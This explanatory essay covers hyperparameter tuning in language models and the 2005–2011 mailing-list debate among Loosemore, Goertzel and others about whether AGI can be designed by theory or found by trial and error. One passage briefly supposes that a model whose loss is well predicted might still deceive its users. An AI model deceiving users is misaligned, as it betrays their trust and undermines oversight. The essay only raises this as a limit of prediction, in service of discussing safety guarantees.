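# Tuning Complex AI Systems: Whether Engineers Need a Theory or Can Rely on Trial and Error

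## What is tuned in an AI system, and why interdependence makes it hard

Tuning an AI system means choosing values for the settings its builders must fix before it can learn, such as its size, the speed at which it learns and the material it learns from. A large system has dozens of these settings, and the best value of one usually depends on the values of others. Between 2005 and 2011, three researchers argued, largely on mailing lists, about what this interdependence means for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to deal with the full range of problems that people can. Richard Loosemore drew on the study of complex systems, Ben Goertzel was building an AGI design named Novamente, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to make sure that such a system would be safe. They disagreed about whether a theory could tell engineers how to set up the system, whether trial and error could work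 without one, and whether either would be enough for safety. They had hand-designed architectures in mind, but deep learning took over the field soon afterwards, which changed what people tune and gave researchers measurements that none of the three had.

### Weights and settings

A present-day language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The arithmetic uses stored numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training starts with random weights, runs text through the network and automatically adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, the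 loss on that token is ln 4, about 1.39.

Settings, or hyperparameters, are the choices that engineers make before or around this process. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) include the network's architecture as well as numbers like the learning rate. They treat a full set of choices as a point in a space with one dimension per setting. Training with those choices produces a score, which varies a little from run to run because the random starting weights and the order of the data also affect it.

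The older dispute uses the word "parameters" for settings, but engineers now also use it for weights. Loosemore's usual example was a system that stores statements such as "I like cats" along with a number for how true each one is. In a message to Ed Porter, a fellow member of an AGI mailing list, on 7 December 2007, he added another number for how reliable the first one was. Designers of such a system have to decide how these numbers combine and how far new evidence should move them. In the same message, Loosemore separated the mechanisms that a system builds out of experience from those that people design, and he wanted the search for each considered separately. That distinction is close to the one between weights and settings. With deep learning, systems now learn much of what people once designed. For example, whatever a language model holds about cats is in weights set by training, not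 in statements entered by engineers.

### What engineers choose in a language model

People still have many settings to decide. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained a small language model, includes the settings file for its test model, which has about a billion weights. The file sets the network's width (2,048 numbers to represent each token), its depth (16 layers) and the data mixture (70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics).

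Engineers also tune the settings of the training process. At each training step, the network processes a batch of text, here about 1.5 million tokens. For every weight, training computes a gradient, which measures how much the loss on that batch would change if the weight moved slightly. The learning rate determines how far the weights move in response. Hugging Face tried four learning rates on the test model. At 0.05, the loss rose sharply early on and never recovered; at 0.0001, training was stable but slow; 0.0005 and 0.005 did about equally well. Another setting, weight decay, shrinks every weight a little at each step to keep any from growing too large.

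Even the learning rate involves several settings, because someone has to choose its peak, the length of the climb, the shape of the descent and the final value. In Hugging Face's file, the rate climbs for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0005, then falls along a cosine curve for 18,000 steps to a tenth of the peak. Engineers keep some settings mostly out of custom. The optimiser, the procedure that converts gradients into weight changes, has settings of its own, and three generations of Meta's Llama models and three of DeepSeek's used the same three values for them. Hugging Face's writers wonder whether those values were right from the start or whether others would work better.

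All of this belongs to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Engineers train the model further on examples of good answers, and often by reinforcement learning, which uses a score to favour some of the model's answers over others. They have to choose the examples, what the score should favour, a new learning rate, how far the model may drift from its pre-trained state, and when to stop. These choices mainly affect how the model behaves towards people and tasks, rather than how capable it is. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, divides the process into six stages, from preparing the data to evaluating the result. Engineers at each later stage have to work with the results of earlier choices.

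### Coupling: the learning rate and the batch size

Two settings are coupled when the best value of one depends on the value of the other. The learning rate and the batch size are the standard example. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text, and averaging over B samples divides the variance of that noise by B. In the simplest optimiser, the change to the weights is the learning rate η times the gradient, so the variance of the change is proportional to η²/B. An engineer who makes the batch four times as large can therefore double the learning rate without making the steps noisier. Hugging Face gives this square-root rule as a rule of thumb and warns that its details depend on the optimiser.

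Measurements roughly agree with the rule. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens at a fixed model size and found that the best learning rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.56. An eightfold larger batch therefore needed a learning rate about 3.2 times higher. With this adjustment, the lowest loss reached varied by at most 0.004 across batch sizes. But the rule has a limit. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites a result in which the best learning rate stops rising and starts to fall once the batch passes a size that depends on the noise in the gradient.

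Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, mapped the coupling in more detail. They trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion weights at many combinations of five learning rates and seven batch sizes. For each model size and amount of data they fitted the loss with a quadratic formula:

L = β₀ + β₁η + β₂η² + β₃b + β₄b² + β₅ηb

The last term couples the learning rate to the batch size. At a given batch size b, the learning rate with the lowest loss is −(β₁ + β₅b)/(2β₂). Because β₅ is not zero, this rate depends on b, and larger batches needed higher learning rates. If β₅ were zero, engineers could tune the learning rate once and keep it for every batch size.

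Their study also shows that the right advice about one setting can depend on what happens to another. When a model trains on more text, the learning rate should go down if the batch size is held fixed, but up if both settings are tuned together. By their fitted formulas, ten times as much text calls for a batch nearly three times as large and a learning rate about a fifth higher. Ajroldi and colleagues suggest that more text favours larger batches, which in turn favour higher learning rates.

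Someone who tunes one setting at a time can easily miss how the settings depend on each other. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a Romanian language model whose developers tried seven batch sizes at one fixed learning rate and found that 64 examples per step worked best. They cautioned that 64 was best for that learning rate and might not be best in general. They then varied the learning rate at a batch size of 256. The two studies left most combinations untested, including a batch size of 64 with any other learning rate.

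The more thorough approach is to fit learning rate and batch size together. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model with 80 billion weights, does this using smaller models of about 5 and 10 billion weights. It fits a surface of loss over the two settings and takes the lowest point, then compares the result with a formula from another model's developers, who used the same optimiser. At the same batch size, the paper's own fit gave a learning rate of 0.00051, while the other formula gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for a different schedule. The paper also reports that the fit depends strongly on which text is used to measure the loss, so even when two settings are tuned together, their best values still depend on other choices.

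### From 120 trials to a trillion

Suppose a system has twelve settings, and an engineer wants to try ten values of each. If the settings are independent, the engineer can tune each in turn while holding the others fixed, which takes 12 × 10 = 120 trials. If any setting may depend on all the others in any way, the engineer must try all 10¹² combinations to be certain of finding the best one. Some systems fall between these two cases because their settings form groups, and settings depend on each other within a group but not across groups.

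| How the twelve settings are coupled | Trials | Time on one processor, at an hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 120 | 5 days |
| Six pairs | 600 | 25 days |
| Four groups of three | 4,000 | 5½ months |
| Two groups of six | 2,000,000 | 228 years |
| One group of twelve | 1,000,000,000,000 | 114 million years |

An hour per trial is optimistic. One training run of Hugging Face's small test model uses eight processors for a day and a half, or nearly 300 processor-hours. Nobody attempts the bottom row. Because components "often interact in nonlinear ways", Hugging Face recommends testing one promising change against the current design, keeping it if it helps, and then testing the next change against the improved design.

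The bottom row also assumes that a trial gives no information about nearby settings, and this assumption adds more to the difficulty than coupling does. Suppose instead that a formula like that of Ajroldi and colleagues described the loss exactly, over the whole range and without noise. For twelve settings, with a coupling term for every pair, the formula has 91 coefficients, so 91 well-placed trials would determine them all, fewer than the 120 for independent settings. Coupling is therefore much easier to handle when the loss surface is smooth than when it is jagged. Lourie and colleagues found a smooth quadratic shape near the best settings of three small networks, where the number of directions that matter (the effective dimension) was smaller than the number of settings.

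Tuning can also fail because the system has the wrong settings to tune, a difficulty the table leaves out because it takes the list of settings as given. Loosemore pressed this point in an exchange that James Ratcliff, another list member, quoted in his reply. If storing truth as a number is itself the mistake, and a system built that way fails as it grows, then no choice of numbers will fix it, even if the engineer runs all 10¹² trials. Real systems lie somewhere between the table's top row and this case, and a large part of the dispute is about where.

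### What an adequate theory would have to do

People in this debate often argued about different things because "theory" can mean at least three things here. One is a way to predict exactly what a system will do from its design alone. Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, denied that this is possible even for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He thought nobody would ever find a function that takes those rules and returns all the regular patterns that appear on the grid.

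A more modest theory predicts coarse quantities, such as averages and totals, and leaves the details alone. Gan and colleagues describe one for the data mixture. If rⱼ is the share of the training text that comes from source j, the loss on test text of kind i is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ)

where cᵢ, kᵢ and the tᵢⱼ are constants that engineers fit on small, cheap runs. The formula then predicts the loss for mixtures that nobody has tried. It gives no hint of what the model will answer to any particular question. Scaling laws, which predict loss from model size, data and computation, belong to the same family.

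The last meaning is a guarantee about conduct. In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) asked only that the system's goals stay reliably within certain bounds, which he called "a very specific and limited kind of predictability". This was his own position and, to a lesser extent, that of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He agreed that predicting much more than the goals would be impossible, and was content for the system to surprise its makers in every other way.

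An argument against one of these theories does not necessarily apply to the others. Loosemore could be entirely right about the Game of Life, and engineers could still predict loss to the second decimal place. Those engineers may still have no idea whether the model will deceive its users. Wilson's guarantee would not require exact predictions, but it would require an understanding of goals that a formula for average loss does not provide.

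Loosemore held that no theory can derive an intelligent system's overall behaviour from its parts, so researchers must find working designs by systematic experiment and should keep those designs close to the human mind. Goertzel granted that tuning an AGI from outside is probably intractable, but argued that a well-built system can tune itself. Yudkowsky held that people must understand what they are doing before they build a system meant to be safe. Many engineers who train language models today hold a fourth view, that careful measurement on small runs can largely replace a theory. Hugging Face calls machine learning "very much an experimental science".

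## Loosemore's case that no theory can connect an intelligent system's parts to its behaviour

Loosemore also wanted AI to become an experimental science, but he wanted researchers to try out different designs, whereas engineers of language models mostly try out settings for a design they have already chosen. His reason was what he called the complex systems problem. He set it out in a September 2005 message to Yudkowsky on the SL4 mailing list, which he reposted in 2006 in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. An academic version, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, followed in 2007, and he was still citing it against critics years later.

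Loosemore argues that certain kinds of mechanism tend to produce overall behaviour that nobody can derive from the mechanisms, and that every intelligent system will contain mechanisms of those kinds. He concludes that researchers who start from the behaviour they want and reason back to the parts that should produce it will probably choose the wrong parts.

### What the Game of Life is supposed to show

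In Conway's Game of Life, Loosemore's main example, every cell of the grid has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. If the only cells that are on are three in a horizontal row, the two end cells each have one neighbour that is on, so they turn off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells just above and below it have three, so they turn on. The row becomes a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again.

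Other patterns are more surprising. Five cells in the right arrangement make a glider, which reappears after four steps one cell further along the diagonal. A glider gun is a larger pattern that returns to its original shape at regular intervals and sends out a new glider each time. The rules contain nothing about movement. Anyone shown a glider can check by hand that it travels, but Conway's collaborators first came across one while following another pattern step by step.

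In Loosemore's view, equations can solve only a tiny fraction of the problems one can write down, and many of the rest are impossible to solve, however skilled the mathematician. He said a system had a "global-local disconnect" if it behaved in regular ways as a whole but nobody could derive those regularities from the rules governing its parts. He called only such systems "complex", however complicated others might be. Most systems with many adapting parts, he wrote, either behave chaotically or freeze soon after being switched on, and only some of the remainder show this kind of regularity.

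Other people define complexity without bringing in impossibility. *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")* (1997), an online notebook that its author still revises, defines complex processes as nonlinear ones that have many strongly interacting components and take a lot of information to understand. It adds that the interactions must not be so strong that a few quantities describe the whole. A system whose parts interact very strongly can therefore still have a simple description. Loosemore inferred directly from such interactions that no theory can connect an intelligent system's parts to its behaviour.

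### Four features that he thought were enough

In April 2008, Loosemore listed on his blog the four features of mechanisms he had in mind. Memory means that a component uses stored information about what it was doing earlier. Development means that a component changes its character over time. Identity means that the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, not only on their types. Nonlinearity means that effects do not simply add up or grow in proportion to their causes. He wrote that these four "are enough", and challenged readers to find any system, natural or engineered, that has all of them and that anybody understands.

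Physicists have a very good theory of gases, but gas molecules have no memory, never change, and are interchangeable with others of their kind, as one oxygen molecule is with another. Traders in a market remember past deals, learn from them and trust some partners more than others. Loosemore counted national economies and brains among complex systems.

Loosemore supported the link by suggesting that if one listed all the systems that people have described as complex, their mechanisms would turn out to be "tangled and nonlinear", with components that depend on each other in ways no clean equation captures. He admitted that this common quality was very hard to define, and even that no fixed set of features always produces complexity. The second admission is hard to reconcile with four features being enough. Cells in his favourite example, the Game of Life, remember nothing except their present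 state, never change their rules and are interchangeable, so of the four features they have only nonlinearity. This does not contradict him, since he never said that all four were necessary. But it means that his clearest case of a disconnect is no evidence that memory, development and identity produce one.

The step from complex systems to AI is easier to accept, because any AGI has to learn, and a learning system stores its past, changes over time and treats particular things differently. Loosemore observed that designers who said their systems lacked these features had usually left out how the systems would develop. He expected most of the trouble in the part of a system that learns to connect its internal symbols with things in the world.

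In 2005 Loosemore argued against the Bayesian approach that Yudkowsky favoured, which revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. As Loosemore understood the plan, designers wanted a system that would reason in a Bayesian way as a whole, so they proposed to build it from parts that did the same. Loosemore replied that a complex system with the same behaviour at both levels would be a "freak", unlike any studied before. He predicted that it would work well with a few well-structured facts from its programmers, then gradually seize up. It would be like tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which seem to fit until the area gets large.

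Yudkowsky asked Loosemore to name one subtlety of intelligence that Bayesian theory could not describe, given unlimited computing power. Loosemore refused because he thought the challenge was empty. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition could have issued it too, since with enough epicycles (circles that ride on other circles) they could fit any planetary path. Yudkowsky answered that if planets really move in ellipses, and ellipses take too much computation, an engineer may well use epicycles but should know about the ellipses to choose good epicycles. Loosemore replied that his argument was "at the paradigm level". He pointed out that Copernicus could not name an observation that Ptolemy's followers were unable to explain either.

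Loosemore and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky had compared Bayesian theory to knowing how to measure the lift on a wing, which is not the same as knowing how to build an aeroplane. That comparison is compatible with Loosemore's warning that engineers cannot work out what a system's parts should be from the standard for judging its reasoning. Copernicus had a rival model, whereas Loosemore said in 2005 that there were other ways to build an AGI but declined to discuss them until his critics had understood the problem.

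### The 1% that nobody could have deduced

In 2008 he gave a more concrete, made-up example on an AGI mailing list. Suppose that evolution built minds out of "concept-builder" units that constantly struggle with each other. Most are asleep at any moment. Some produce new units, and some become fixated on a small cluster of others and what those are doing. Someone looking inside would still see plenty of order. One unit would seem to represent chairs and another desperation, and the birth of a unit would look like two old concepts combining into a new one.

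In Loosemore's story, the struggle keeps the system in balance. He compared it to an ecology, where species hold each other in check without cooperating. An engineer might naturally dismiss the struggle as noise and build a tidier version, with a precise meaning for every unit and precise rules for making new ones, but that version does not work. The system might be 99% understandable and still depend on a 1% that appears to serve no purpose.

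Knowing what the tidy version fails to do would not help the engineer find the missing 1%, because in the story what a mechanism looks like is unrelated to what it does for the whole system. The engineer could only go through all possible mechanisms, and might find that no addition makes the design work. This is worse than the search over 10¹² combinations, where the engineer at least knew which twelve settings to vary.

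Loosemore left the builder with three options. The first was to build the tidy version anyway and hope it worked, which he thought many AI researchers were doing. The second was to build it and then search for what was missing. He put Goertzel in this group, and thought the search would take forever even if it needed only a billionth of the effort evolution had spent. Goertzel replied that a well-built system could tune itself. Loosemore chose the third option, which was to build something as close as possible to the human mind, where evolution has already done the searching, and to close the remaining gap by adjusting settings.

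Loosemore used the example to ask how likely it was that intelligence depends on such mechanisms, and he did not claim to know that it does. In 2006 he had even allowed that a full Bayesian AGI might turn out not to be complex, which he would have found "extraordinarily interesting". But he believed that nobody could ever work out the exact risk, so he concluded that builders should assume the worst.

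That conclusion holds only if the precaution's drawbacks are small compared with the danger, and they were not obviously small. Loosemore had told Porter in December 2007 that he kept his design close to human cognition. Porter took this to mean waiting for scientists to reverse engineer the brain. He replied that the delay would postpone whatever good AGI could do and leave the field to less decent groups, any of which might build an AGI within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. He expected early designs to contain the kind of mistakes Loosemore described, and programmers to revise those designs as they do with any new type of software.

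### Theoretical psychology

Loosemore objected to fixing a design first and then tuning it. He accepted experiment, and even adjusting numbers once the right design was in place. He contrasted two designs. The first stores a truth value with each statement, and tuning might never make it work. The second stores only connected symbols whose contents nobody can interpret, and produces a truth value by running an operation on a group of them. Ratcliff replied that the second design would need tuning as well, and that either design, given the information that someone likes cats, would have to revise it when given an example of a cat the person dislikes. Both points are true, but neither explains how tuning could replace one architecture with another.

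The 2007 paper called the alternative "theoretical psychology". Researchers would guess at local mechanisms for intelligence, build systems that use them, and run systematic experiments to find out how the mechanisms relate to the performance of the whole system. Loosemore said that the few previous attempts at something similar had quickly produced impressive results. In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2013), he proposed replacing individual models of the mind with "generators", which have adjustable parameters and produce large sets of models. A framework, meaning a prototype of a unified theory of cognition, would organise the generators, and researchers would look for models that satisfy one another's constraints. His own framework was a generalised form of connectionism, the approach that explains thought with networks of simple units. He thought the method would need new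 software tools.

This remedy combines two proposals, one better supported than the other. If nobody can derive behaviour from mechanisms, it makes sense to build many systems and watch what they do. Staying close to the human mind is more doubtful. John Rose, another member of the list, suspected that evolution on Earth had never reached some workable designs. He also remarked that a monkey's brain is already close to a human one, which points to a difficulty with Loosemore's proposal. In the concept-builder story, a version that is 99% right fails because it lacks an ingredient that looks like noise. Psychologists who copy the human mind can copy only what they have noticed, so their version could lack the same ingredient. Loosemore relied on "some jiggling of parameters" to close the gap. That works only if designs near the human one behave in nearly human ways, and he gave no reason in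 his argument to expect that they do.

### Systems that work anyway

Porter made his main objection in April 2008, in response to the four features. He was sure that engineers had built many systems with all four, and that these systems worked more or less as planned. His best example was Google's search engine. It has memory, adapts its indexes, distinguishes individual users, and makes many of its decisions nonlinearly, yet it had run stably for about a decade. He also mentioned SOAR and LIDA, two architectures that apply a common learning mechanism to many types of problem.

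Loosemore replied that he had never said narrow AI could not work, only that nobody could extend such systems into an AGI. He said their builders had been "mollycoddling" them with short runs, restricted environments and symbols whose meanings programmers had supplied. Once a system had to look after itself for a lifetime, he argued, the effects of complexity would take over. Porter pointed out that the blog post contained no such limit. He also asked how large a system had to be, or how much of each feature it needed, before design became impossible, but Loosemore had no figure to offer.

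Without a threshold, nobody can use the four features to tell which projects will fail. Any system that works counts as too small or too sheltered, and any that breaks down counts as confirmation. Google is consistent with part of Loosemore's claim, since an engineer can make a search engine work without being able to derive its behaviour from its parts, and Porter himself allowed for "a little experimentation". But Loosemore had also written that no engineer had ever tried to make such a system conform to behaviour chosen in advance, and a search engine is a plain counterexample. Porter agreed that getting all the parts of an AGI to work together automatically was the one really big problem besides hardware and programming tools. He thought Loosemore had added only a stronger doubt that people were clever enough to solve it.

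Abram Demski, who wrote about the 2007 paper on his blog in March 2008, accepted the disconnect but questioned the conclusion Loosemore drew from it. He relied on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome one can learn only by running them. A planning program has to search through many possible plans. If its designer could predict the best plan from the program's rules, nobody would need the program. One should therefore expect a principled design to be unpredictable, and that is no reason to give it up. A designer can prove that a search will return the shortest route between two cities without knowing which route that is.

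Demski conceded that engineers may have to find good approximations by experiment. Hard problems force a system to approximate at every step, and good approximations often do not follow from the statement of the problem. He concluded that theory should state what the system should achieve, and that engineers would find many of the mechanisms for achieving it by experiment.

Loosemore replied in the comments that his claim was about low-level mechanisms, and that he was not inferring that intelligence is complex from the difficulty of tasks such as planning. He wrote that some early decisions can confine designers to a part of the design space that contains no solution. Every working design might contain a few mechanisms that mean nothing at the level of thought and only hold the rest of the system together. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that steady improvement in planners will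 produce an AGI. It does not refute Demski's central point, because researchers could still use theory to define the goal even if they could find the parts only by experiment.

A commenter on the same blog objected that programmers write useful software every day, even though people have known since Turing that no general method predicts what a program will do from its description, and programmers can prove only some subroutines correct, not whole systems. Loosemore said that his argument was empirical and did not depend on mathematical incomputability. He could also have replied that programmers keep software manageable by limiting how its parts interact, which may not be possible in a mind. On SL4, Wilson (2005) had in effect already taken the opposite view to Loosemore's. He preferred AGI designs that people could formally verify, and expected them to resemble software more than organisms.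 If such designs exist, engineers can choose to avoid the complex interactions that concerned Loosemore. Loosemore had asked his opponents to build one that forms new and increasingly abstract concepts in subjects far from its original programming. Neither side could settle this without a working system.

### Fifty years of failure as evidence

Loosemore thought the history of AI supported his view. He told Demski that if researchers ignored the complex systems problem, they would start new approaches, get bogged down and abandon them. They would make small gains in specific areas but never combine them. He said fifty years of AI had looked "exactly" like this. Yet he also said that no clear evidence for his theory would ever appear, because researchers would always find it easier to believe that AI was harder than they had thought and needed more work.

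These two claims weaken each other. A record of failure supports a theory only to the extent that the failure was more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose the record was 90% likely if Loosemore was right, and 80% likely if AI was simply a hard problem in its early decades. Someone who started out 50% confident in Loosemore's theory should then become 53% confident. Loosemore conceded that the ordinary explanation fits the record comfortably, so the record gives his theory little support.

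Another explanation for the lack of progress is that few people were trying for much of the period. According to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, "general-purpose system" and "human-level AI" were nearly taboo topics for several decades. A dedicated research field began only with a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin started compiling in 2001.

Success would have been much more informative than failure, and language models have since had a good deal of it. They have made large advances in general learning, where Loosemore expected little progress if researchers kept to their old methods. Their developers took designs that worked on a small scale, then enlarged and adjusted them, an approach he considered absurd for a complex system. They also succeeded without staying close to human cognition, so his preferred solution was not the only one.

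Loosemore's view of hand-built intelligence has held up better. Engineers produce a language model's weights by training, not by deducing its inner workings from the behaviour they want. The network's parts are as tangled and nonlinear as anything on his list. Language models are therefore not an example of the clean, derivable AGI that he challenged Yudkowsky to produce.

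## Goertzel's answer that an intelligent system can tune itself

When engineers train a neural network, a program sets the weights. Goertzel wanted an AGI to tune its own settings in a similar way. In December 2007, Loosemore complained on the AGI list that people had answered his argument with nothing but intuition. Goertzel replied, in a message Ratcliff later quoted, that Loosemore's argument depended on intuitions too. He agreed that an AGI would contain a great deal of complexity, and that tuning all its settings from outside would therefore probably be intractable for people. But he thought self-tuning was "part of the key to intelligence", and that a system built the right way could manage its own complexity by adjusting its own settings.

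Ratcliff agreed and described how people might guide the process. A teacher would tell the system not to touch something because the effect would be bad. The system would then work out which of its many internal numbers to change and check later whether the changes had helped, so the teacher would never need to know the numbers.

Loosemore accepted part of this. He told Porter that the mechanisms a system builds from experience can help tune its settings, but that designers would still have to test their own mechanisms while the system was adapting in its own way. Porter hoped instead to reduce the number of settings by using much the same architecture throughout most of the machine.

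### Who tunes the tuner?

Goertzel himself raised the objection that if component A2 tunes a complex component A1, then A2 must be complex too and will need its own tuner. He answered that a component of complexity X needs a tuner of complexity "a bit less than X". Each successive tuner can be simpler than the last, so the chain can end at one that people can set by hand.

Goertzel claimed that engineers can build an AGI out of complex components that each have a simpler tuner, not that every complex component has one. He suggested that this was "pretty much the ONLY way to do it". He said Novamente's design relied on the same logic in many places, though he had not built it as a literal chain of tuners. He called the argument conceptual and left complexity undefined, because a definition would lead to more mathematics than he had time for in an email.

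The number of tuners needed depends on what "a bit less" means. Suppose complexity is a single number, the original component has a complexity of 1,000, and people can tune anything of complexity 10 or below. If each tuner is half as complex as the thing it tunes, a chain of seven is enough. If each is only 10% simpler, the chain needs 44 tuners, and their complexities add up to nearly nine times that of the original component. If the reductions shrink from 100 to 50 to 25 and so on, complexity never falls below 800 and the chain never ends. Goertzel's answer therefore requires the reductions to add up to enough that people can tune the last tuner, and somebody has to build all the tuners.

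Deep learning has since shown that the savings can be very large. A short training procedure with a handful of settings adjusts billions of weights, and engineers choose those settings themselves, so no further tuner is needed. The procedure can be this simple because the gradient tells it which way to move each weight. Goertzel's tuners would often have had no such guide. Porter worried about this with MOSES, the part of Novamente that used a genetic algorithm, a method that varies candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. He wrote that such algorithms had succeeded where people had "a clearly defined and measurable fitness function". He did not know what would happen if a genetic algorithm controlled an AGI's high-level behaviour, which often has no simple score, or if many such algorithms interacted.

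In a journal editorial on systems that program themselves, Thorisson (2009) also held that the regress has to stop at some level. He added that more levels make a system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. This raises a difficulty for Goertzel's proposal to manage complexity through self-tuning, because each tuner is one more part that interacts with the rest.

### When the architecture is the mistake

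Loosemore replied to Ratcliff mainly with the truth-value example, this time using it against self-tuning. If storing truth values is itself the mistake, a tuner inside the system can change any of the numbers but cannot discover that there should be none. Nor can it stop the system and rebuild it around the other design, which works out truth only when needed. Loosemore concluded that designs would have to be flexible "at the design level", which is much more than tuning.

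Ratcliff thought the two designs were closer than this, because a practical system would store few truth values with the statements themselves. It might calculate a temporary value of 0.9 for "I like cats" from other facts, such as that the speaker said so (1.0) and likes a cat called Rosemary (0.8). Such a system already works out truth when needed, though from facts that have their own numbers. That makes truth values a weaker example, but Loosemore's argument would apply equally to any other feature that the designers had fixed and the tuner could not change.

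A better answer is to let the tuner change the architecture. Thorisson describes a level of self-programming at which a system can replace some or all of the programs its designers gave it. Such a system could abandon truth values. However, it would have vastly more options to search, and it would need some way to tell that truth values, rather than one of its many other features, caused its failures.

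### How the parts of a mind might help each other

Goertzel had a further reason, which he called cognitive synergy, to expect that a well-designed system could manage itself. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2018), he says that a general intelligence must have different learning processes for different kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and events. Each process tends to run into an explosion of possibilities, and the processes have to help each other.

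Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, describe such an explosion as high entropy in the choices open to a process. For example, a reasoning process is stuck if it has a thousand possible next steps and no reason to prefer any of them. A second process, which spreads attention from important items to related ones, might cut the thousand to a few. Roughly, in Goertzel's formal version, two processes have synergy if handing the stuck one's problem to the other, letting it work and taking back the result takes fewer resources than letting the stuck one carry on alone.

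This is more attractive than the chain of tuners, because the parts can correct each other and none of them has to come last. But it addresses a different problem from Loosemore's. Another list member, Mike Tintner, had assumed that Loosemore was talking about computational explosions. Loosemore replied that an algorithm might be perfectly intelligent and yet need a computer the size of a galaxy, and that nothing would then be wrong with the algorithm. He was concerned with algorithms that never work at any size, and may even get worse as they grow, because they lack subtle changes that no designer would think of. Synergy could prevent a computational explosion in a sound design, but Goertzel still needed a reason to think he would arrive at one.

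### Ten components, of which eight are not enough

Cognitive synergy also makes it harder to find a good design by experiment. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) call a property of a whole system "tricky" if its existence depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built, and they suggest that general intelligence is tricky. In their illustration, a human-level AGI needs ten components. The system is badly impaired with only eight and can hardly do anything with six or seven.

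They then add a stronger assumption, that for any particular task some much simpler program will do better than six of the ten components. One reason, which they had found in their own work on OpenCog, the successor to Novamente, is that a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. If they are right, and the test is to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, a program written only for that task will beat an AGI that is 60% complete, and a team that judged designs by their scores would drop the AGI.

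Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers should not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since "2/3 of a human brain may not be much use". They said they were not making an excuse to avoid tests and would celebrate if anyone found a good test. But a hopeless design would also produce poor intermediate results, so a team can't use their argument to tell whether it should continue.

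The consequences are worse for trial and error. Suppose each of the ten components has ten possible versions, only one of which is right. If every correct choice raised the score, an engineer could find the full design in at most 100 trials. But suppose the score stays at zero until eight components are right. A design picked at random then has about one chance in 2.7 million of scoring above zero. Once the engineer has such a design, 90 more trials are enough, because there are 90 ways to change one component. Almost all the trials go into finding the first design that scores above zero, and a system that tunes itself by the same score has the same odds of finding one.

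It may be hard to tell even from a low score what to fix. Tom Michael, who assesses people with brain injuries, commented under the essay that psychologists can measure quite reliably whether a patient has trouble planning. But planning requires several processes to work together, and it is very hard to tell which ones the injury has damaged in a particular patient.

In another comment, Goertzel accepted that a team working within one approach can measure its progress, as long as it has confidence in that approach. Self-tuning can use such measures too. If the team's theory is that reasoning and attention should help each other, a tuner can measure how often they do, well before the whole system can make coffee. But the measure is only as good as the theory behind it. The more an AGI depends on synergy, the more its builders need to get the design right by thinking about it, because they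 will learn little from experiments until late in development.

Goertzel also predicted how AGI programs would perform on a wide variety of tasks not announced in advance. He expected most programs to do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve sharply, and then progress steadily.

### Whether better designs lie close by

Loosemore was largely sympathetic to the essay. He commented that "trickiness" was a better name for his global-local disconnect, though he expected to find it inside the components as well as between them. Goertzel agreed and said that most of OpenCog's modules were tricky inside too.

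Loosemore then restated the complex systems problem in a way that Goertzel found clearer than any earlier version. He described two spaces, one in which each point is a complete choice of mechanisms and another in which each point is a way of behaving. The design-to-behaviour map, B, assigns to each design x the resulting behaviour B(x). A team whose design x works poorly may want a slightly better behaviour, B(y), and would like y to be close to x. Loosemore believed that in many places y is very far from x. Tuning would then begin to "thrash", the programmers would make no progress, and nobody would know why. He called this a "You Can't Get There From Here" trap.

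Loosemore described both his own worry and the essay's as a lack of smoothness in the map, but they are different. The essay's worry is that a small change in design can ruin the behaviour, while in Loosemore's trap a small improvement in behaviour requires a huge change in design. The trap can exist even on a smooth map. Suppose a design has a single setting, and performance rises gently to a peak of 50 when the setting is 1, falls away, and rises gently to a peak of 51 when the setting is 9. An engineer at the first peak finds that every small step lowers performance. Smoothness makes it easier to predict what a nearby design will do, but does not guarantee that any nearby design is better.

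Loosemore still wanted to stay close to the human mind, and he now gave a reason missing from his earlier argument. He said that evolution had used trial and error to find a region where the map is relatively smooth, so engineers who start near the human design can hope that their tuning will work. This argument has some merit, because evolution mostly proceeds by small changes and could hardly have produced brains if small changes never helped. But evolution varied genes, which control how a brain grows, while engineers vary modules and numbers in a program. A small change in one may correspond to a huge change in the other, so engineers may not find the smoothness that helped evolution.

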